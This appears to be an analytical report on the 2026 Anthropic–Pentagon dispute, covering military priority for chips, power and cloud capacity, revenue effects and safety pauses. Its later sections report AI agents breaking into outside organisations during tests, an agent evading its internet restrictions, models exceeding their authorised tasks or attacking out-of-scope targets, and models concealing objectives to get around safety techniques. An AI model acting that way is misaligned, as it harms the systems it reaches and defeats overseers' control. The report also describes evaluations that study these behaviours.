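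Palantir's executives have also pressed developers to work with the military. In March its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that technology companies that threaten white-collar jobs and "screw the military" could bring about "the nationalization of our technology". In Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has 'lost deterrence'* (2026), Sankar called working with the Pentagon a matter of "national interest".

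Sankar's view of liability suggests a reason to let customers decide how to use AI. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he compared AI to a car. The carmaker is responsible for defects, but a driver who steers into a neighbour's house is responsible for the damage. He was not discussing Anthropic's contract, and the carmaker's responsibility for defects could also support Anthropic's position. Anthropic argued that Claude was too unreliable to choose targets alone, and a carmaker that knows its brakes fail on steep hills has good reason to tell customers not to drive there.

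### First call on chips

A contractor that changes models still needs chips to run the new one. The best-known proposal to give some buyers priority was Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act of 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before they could get a licence to sell them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It would not have put the Pentagon or its contractors ahead of other American buyers, such as social media companies.

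Microsoft, which buys large numbers of these chips, supported the bill. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist. If Nvidia was right, the rule would have delayed few sales, though the company would still have had to prove for each licence that no American customer was waiting. The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that Trump signed in December.

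The Commerce Department then adopted a similar idea by regulation. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which was no longer the company's best. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders. For each product, it may ship at most half as much computing power to China as to American customers. The rule is binding, but the department can change it without Congress.

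Neither measure puts soldiers ahead of American businesses. To do that, the Pentagon would have to use a rated order.

### Federal land and emergency power

Presidents Biden and Trump have both offered federal land for data centres. In January 2025 Biden told the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to lease sites to private developers. Trump replaced that order in July with one that speeds up permits for large data centres and requires the Pentagon to find suitable land on military bases. The Energy Department chose four of its sites that month, and in October the Air Force invited proposals for five bases.

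A later president can revoke these executive orders, as Trump did with Biden's. A lease doesn't by itself give the military any computing power. A company could build on an Air Force base and sell all its capacity to commercial customers unless the lease terms prevented it. Other users of the land may lose out, as may neighbours who need the same electricity if the data centre draws on the local grid.

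A May 2025 order on nuclear reactors comes closer to military priority. It directed the energy secretary to start designating AI data centres linked to Energy Department sites as "critical defense facilities", where appropriate. If the president declares a grid security emergency, an existing law allows the secretary to issue orders to protect the electricity supply to such facilities, which could mean that ordinary customers lose power first.

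So far the government has used its emergency powers over electricity to keep power plants running. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order plants to run during a shortage. In May 2025 the Energy Department used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open just before it was due to close, and then renewed the order. No customer loses electricity under such an order, but customers across the region share the cost.

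During a winter storm in January 2026, the department let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centres, which left more electricity for everyone else. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more, including large data centres, to prepare to be cut off before the operator cuts power to homes. The rule is sensible for most data centres, but a grid operator can't tell from a building's electricity use whether its chips are generating videos or analysing intelligence. If a commercial data centre also serves the military, someone has to arrange an exemption or reliable backup power before the emergency.

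### Reserving computing capacity

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud providers to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". In an emergency, other customers would have slower service or none. The plan does not bind any company.

The United States already has an arrangement of this kind with airlines. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies and become eligible for its peacetime business in return. The Pentagon has called on the fleet only three times, most recently during the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. A cloud version could let a provider sell its reserved chips to ordinary customers on most days, at a discount that reflects the risk of interruption. But unlike an aircraft, which can carry troops soon after it drops its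 passengers, a public cloud could not take classified data in an emergency unless the provider already had approved facilities and tested software.

Building separate capacity for government avoids taking it from existing customers. In November 2025 Amazon Web Services announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in data centres for US government customers, including regions for secret and top-secret data. This needed no new law, but it uses chips and electricity that Amazon could otherwise have used for commercial customers.

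### Destroyers and data centres

The Navy and AI companies both want gas turbines. Each of the Navy's Arleigh Burke-class destroyers has four LM2500 turbine engines. GE Vernova sells generators based on the same engine, and data centre developers buy them because installing them is faster than getting a large grid connection. In 2025 Crusoe, which builds data centres for OpenAI, announced an order for 29 of the generators, which together can supply nearly a gigawatt and use about as many engines as seven destroyers.

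The two versions share a basic design and much of a supply chain, but the finished engines are not interchangeable. Crusoe can place a large order and probably pay a high price for fast delivery. The Navy buys only two or three destroyers in a typical year, so it needs about 8 to 12 engines, but it can use rated orders to get them first. If a factory had 30 engines to deliver in a year and the Navy wanted 12, Crusoe would get 18 and wait for the other 11.

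Putting the Navy's engines first could delay an AI model that another part of the military wants, because OpenAI's models run on the Pentagon's networks and the company needs computing power to train their successors. The delay would be easy to justify if Crusoe's data centre were only going to serve consumers.

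## What the disputes did to revenue and safety commitments

The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost over its two limits was a small part of its business. The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, so the Pentagon would have paid at most $100 million a year on average. That is about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year), which was roughly $14 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*.

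### Revenue through 2026

Anthropic then grew so quickly that the agreement would have made up very little of its revenue. In the table, the 2025 figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and the second- and third-quarter figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The first-quarter figure is Mint's half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

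| Period | Revenue | Revenue at an annual rate | $100 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | 0.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | 0.15% |

Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is six times what the Pentagon agreement could have paid in an average year. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, citing the company's prospectus, reports that contracts with all government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of annual revenue.

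### What Anthropic said it could lose

The larger risk was that private customers would leave. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) summarises sworn evidence that Anthropic's executives gave in March about the first weeks after the ban. Three deals worth more than $180 million in total fell through just before closing. Three customers with government contracts ended their agreements with Anthropic or received government instructions to do so. Other companies asked for the right to cancel at will. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the ban.

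Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The range was wide because the loss depended on how broadly customers interpreted the government's measures. For example, a manufacturer that spends $1 million a year on Claude and earns $500 million from the Pentagon may well drop Claude even if its lawyers think the ban probably doesn't apply.

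The top of Rao's range became less likely after 26 March, when the court blocked Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. Anthropic probably can't recover any losses from the government, which did not dispute this in court.

Estimates of the long-term cost are higher and less reliable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cited unnamed insiders who expected a lasting exclusion to cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts. Military spending on AI would have to grow enormously for that to happen, since the original agreements with four developers had a combined ceiling of $800 million. Adevărul reported that by November Anthropic was claiming the exclusion had already cost it billions in business. No court has assessed that claim, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown.

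### The warnings to investors

Anthropic told investors in its share-offering prospectus, published on 26 October, that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the supply-chain-risk designation. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts, and the dispute could damage the company's reputation whatever the courts decided.

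Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by shareholders, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic expected large losses. But they are broader than a contractor's usual warning. Mint compares them with those of SpaceX, which told investors it could lose government business if its relations with agencies worsened. Anthropic warned that the government's opinion of it could also affect its private customers and partners.

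The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how the government can affect revenue from outside government contracts. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described that problem as the government's power to shut the company down. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the two suspended models had brought in a hypothetical tenth of that and no customers had switched to an older Claude model, 18 days offline would have cost about $230 million, more than the Pentagon agreement's two-year ceiling. The real loss may have been much smaller because many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

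Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, and its share price rose 17 percent on the first day.

### Why growth does not show that the exclusion was cheap

The government argued in court that Anthropic's rising valuation undercut its claim of serious harm. Judge Lin answered that her injunction had protected the company since March. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was in force for only four weeks, so the growth that followed is weak evidence of how a year-long ban would have affected Anthropic.

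When revenue grows this fast, even a large loss of sales can be hard to see in the growth rate. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. If the exclusion had cost it $2 billion in sales, ten times the Pentagon agreement's ceiling, revenue without the exclusion would have been almost 14 times the 2025 figure.

Some evidence suggests that the cost was modest. Anthropic was buying computing power on short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term deals, so losing a customer let it buy less of its most expensive capacity. Its adjusted operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, so if costs had fallen in line with sales, losing $1 billion of revenue would have reduced adjusted profit by about $150 million.

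That cushion may shrink because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, and will owe most of that money whether or not the customers come.

Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Price cuts are a better-documented cause than the Pentagon's exclusion, and a company whose quarterly revenue has passed $11 billion cannot keep doubling it for long. The exclusion was already in force throughout the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. The D.C. Circuit upheld it only five days before the third quarter ended, so the ruling had little time to affect that quarter's revenue.

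The dispute may also have brought Anthropic customers. Its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on the weekend after the ban. A fair estimate of the exclusion's cost would subtract any revenue from this publicity, but Anthropic has not published the figures needed to do that.

### Customers and staff at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon angered some of its users. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent, to almost four times their usual level, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Pentagon deal is a cautionary tale for startups chasing federal contracts*. That figure doesn't measure how many people came back or how much revenue OpenAI lost, and people who use ChatGPT through an employer can't easily leave in protest.

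The backlash affected the contract, since OpenAI announced the surveillance amendment within three days. The company also lost Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work. She resigned in March and said that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

Several hundred Google employees and dozens at OpenAI had already signed an open letter asking their employers to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. Later, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, warning that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" about AI among the people who understand it best.

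Google signed its agreement for classified networks in May anyway. In 2018, staff protests had led it to end its work on Project Maven. One likely reason for the difference is that staff now have fewer other employers to move to. An engineer who left Google over Maven could join a leading AI company with no Pentagon contract, but by 2026 Google, OpenAI and SpaceX had all agreed to classified work, and Anthropic had done it for longer than any of them. Google also had less reason to fear a consumer boycott, because many people use its AI inside products such as its search engine. No public figures show whether Google lost customers because of the May agreement.

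### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

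If Anthropic trained a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the model's safeguards didn't work well enough, the old promise would have required the company to stop. Under the new policy, it might stop if it were a year ahead of everyone else, but it could continue if OpenAI were about to release a similar model. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors carried on.

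His argument is reasonable if the competitors are less careful. The world gains little when the most cautious developer stops and the others release equally dangerous models a month later. But leading developers are usually close together, so a promise that binds a developer only when it has a large lead will rarely take effect. It also lets every developer use the others as an excuse.

The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, which made people suspect a connection. An unnamed source told CNN that the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. The policy's content supports that account, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how customers used Claude, while the pledge to pause was about how Anthropic developed its models. Dropping the pledge did not meet any of Hegseth's demands, which Amodei publicly refused two days later. Anthropic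 could hardly have rewritten such a long policy in response to an ultimatum it received the same day, although the talks had been going badly since December.

Pressure from the Pentagon and Anthropic's change may be indirectly linked. Both Hegseth's January strategy and the new policy treat falling behind a competitor as a serious danger. But competition between AI companies explains the change well enough on its own, and no public document shows that pressure from the Pentagon influenced it.

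### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Both companies paused some of their work later that year. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Anthropic had no pledge to pause by then, so a developer can evidently pause without one, at least briefly and when a competitor is also pausing.

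OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Inference means running a model to answer requests, and tool use lets the model act, for example by searching files or running code. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters.

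Published accounts of these pauses do not report whether military users kept their service. The training pauses probably didn't affect them, because a developer can stop training a new model while its existing models keep running. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its pause. The effect in September is harder to judge, because the press read OpenAI's statement as a pause in training, but its wording also covers running the most capable models with tools. If that included use by customers, it would have affected military staff who used those models as agents, but no source settles whether it did.

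A legal duty to supply would have affected each kind of pause differently. OpenAI could have paused training and still filled a rated order for an existing model, and the pause would have freed some chips for the order. A pause in inference would have conflicted with the order because OpenAI would have been able to run the model but unwilling to. The rules on rated orders contain no general exception for a supplier that has safety concerns about its own product.

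In practice, OpenAI could still have stopped its service on classified networks, but Anthropic could not have stopped Claude there, even if it had found a serious fault.

A duty to supply new models would be the most dangerous kind. Suppose OpenAI had promised the Pentagon its next flagship model by 31 October. When GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, the company would have had to deliver a model that went beyond its instructions or break the contract. Hegseth's January strategy avoids this problem because its 30-day target starts only when a developer releases a model to the public. A contract could also avoid it by letting the developer keep supplying the previous model until the new one passes, so that the military has continuous service and the developer has no reason to rush.

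### Experiments on military tasks

Anthropic's case for keeping people in control of weapons depended on how reliable the models were. Researchers have tested models on foreign-policy decisions, simulated crises and soldiers' questions, but these experiments only partly measure that reliability.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested what seven models recommended countries do in 400 expert-written scenarios covering military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An officer who changed models could therefore get different advice about the same crisis without knowing why. However, the models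 tested are now well out of date, and choosing a policy from a written scenario is much simpler than advising a real government.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated much further in games with one.

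These results are alarming, but 21 games is a small sample, and the models' choices had no real consequences. The models may have treated the exercise as a strategy game, as human players often do. Payne also didn't run the same games with people for comparison. The effect of deadlines is the most useful finding, because real crises have deadlines and a test without one would have made GPT-5.2 look safer than it was.

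FitzGerald and colleagues' study of refusals shows a different kind of unreliability. They also altered a military model to make it refuse less. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of about 2 percent. The Pentagon could therefore get a more compliant model with little loss of ability, though a higher answer rate does not mean the answers are correct.

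These experiments support requiring a person to approve decisions that could escalate a conflict, because a model's advice can change with a deadline or a switch of supplier. They can't show whether autonomous weapons deserve a permanent ban, because none of them tested whether a model can tell a troop carrier from a bus.

That approval does little good if the person has no time to think. Sankar claimed a pace of 1,000 strikes in four hours for Maven, which would give one person about 14 seconds to review each strike. If a model picked the wrong target in 1 percent of cases, a rate made up for illustration, ten of the 1,000 strikes would be mistakes. A tired reviewer who caught half of them would still approve five. A rule on human approval should therefore also set a minimum review time or a maximum number of decisions per hour.

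The experiments most strongly support more testing, on the actual task and under realistic time pressure, with a fresh test for each new version. But even good tests have limits. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. A weapon that passes its tests might still behave differently in battle, which is a good reason to keep a person involved for now.

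### How government access can help safety

Government access can provide some of this testing. Britain's AI Security Institute examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, the institute put the model in a simulated computer network and limited which systems it could attack. Astra attacked targets outside those limits, unprompted, by tampering with software they relied on in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

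The result is useful to anyone planning to give Astra access to military networks, because an agent that exceeds its orders could damage systems its commander did not intend to affect. Ordinary customers could not have run this test, because they get Astra with its classifiers switched on.

The institute published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have received the result earlier, but the first customers had to decide whether to use the model before it was published. Early access would improve safety more if governments and developers agreed to publish such findings before release, without any details that would help an attacker.
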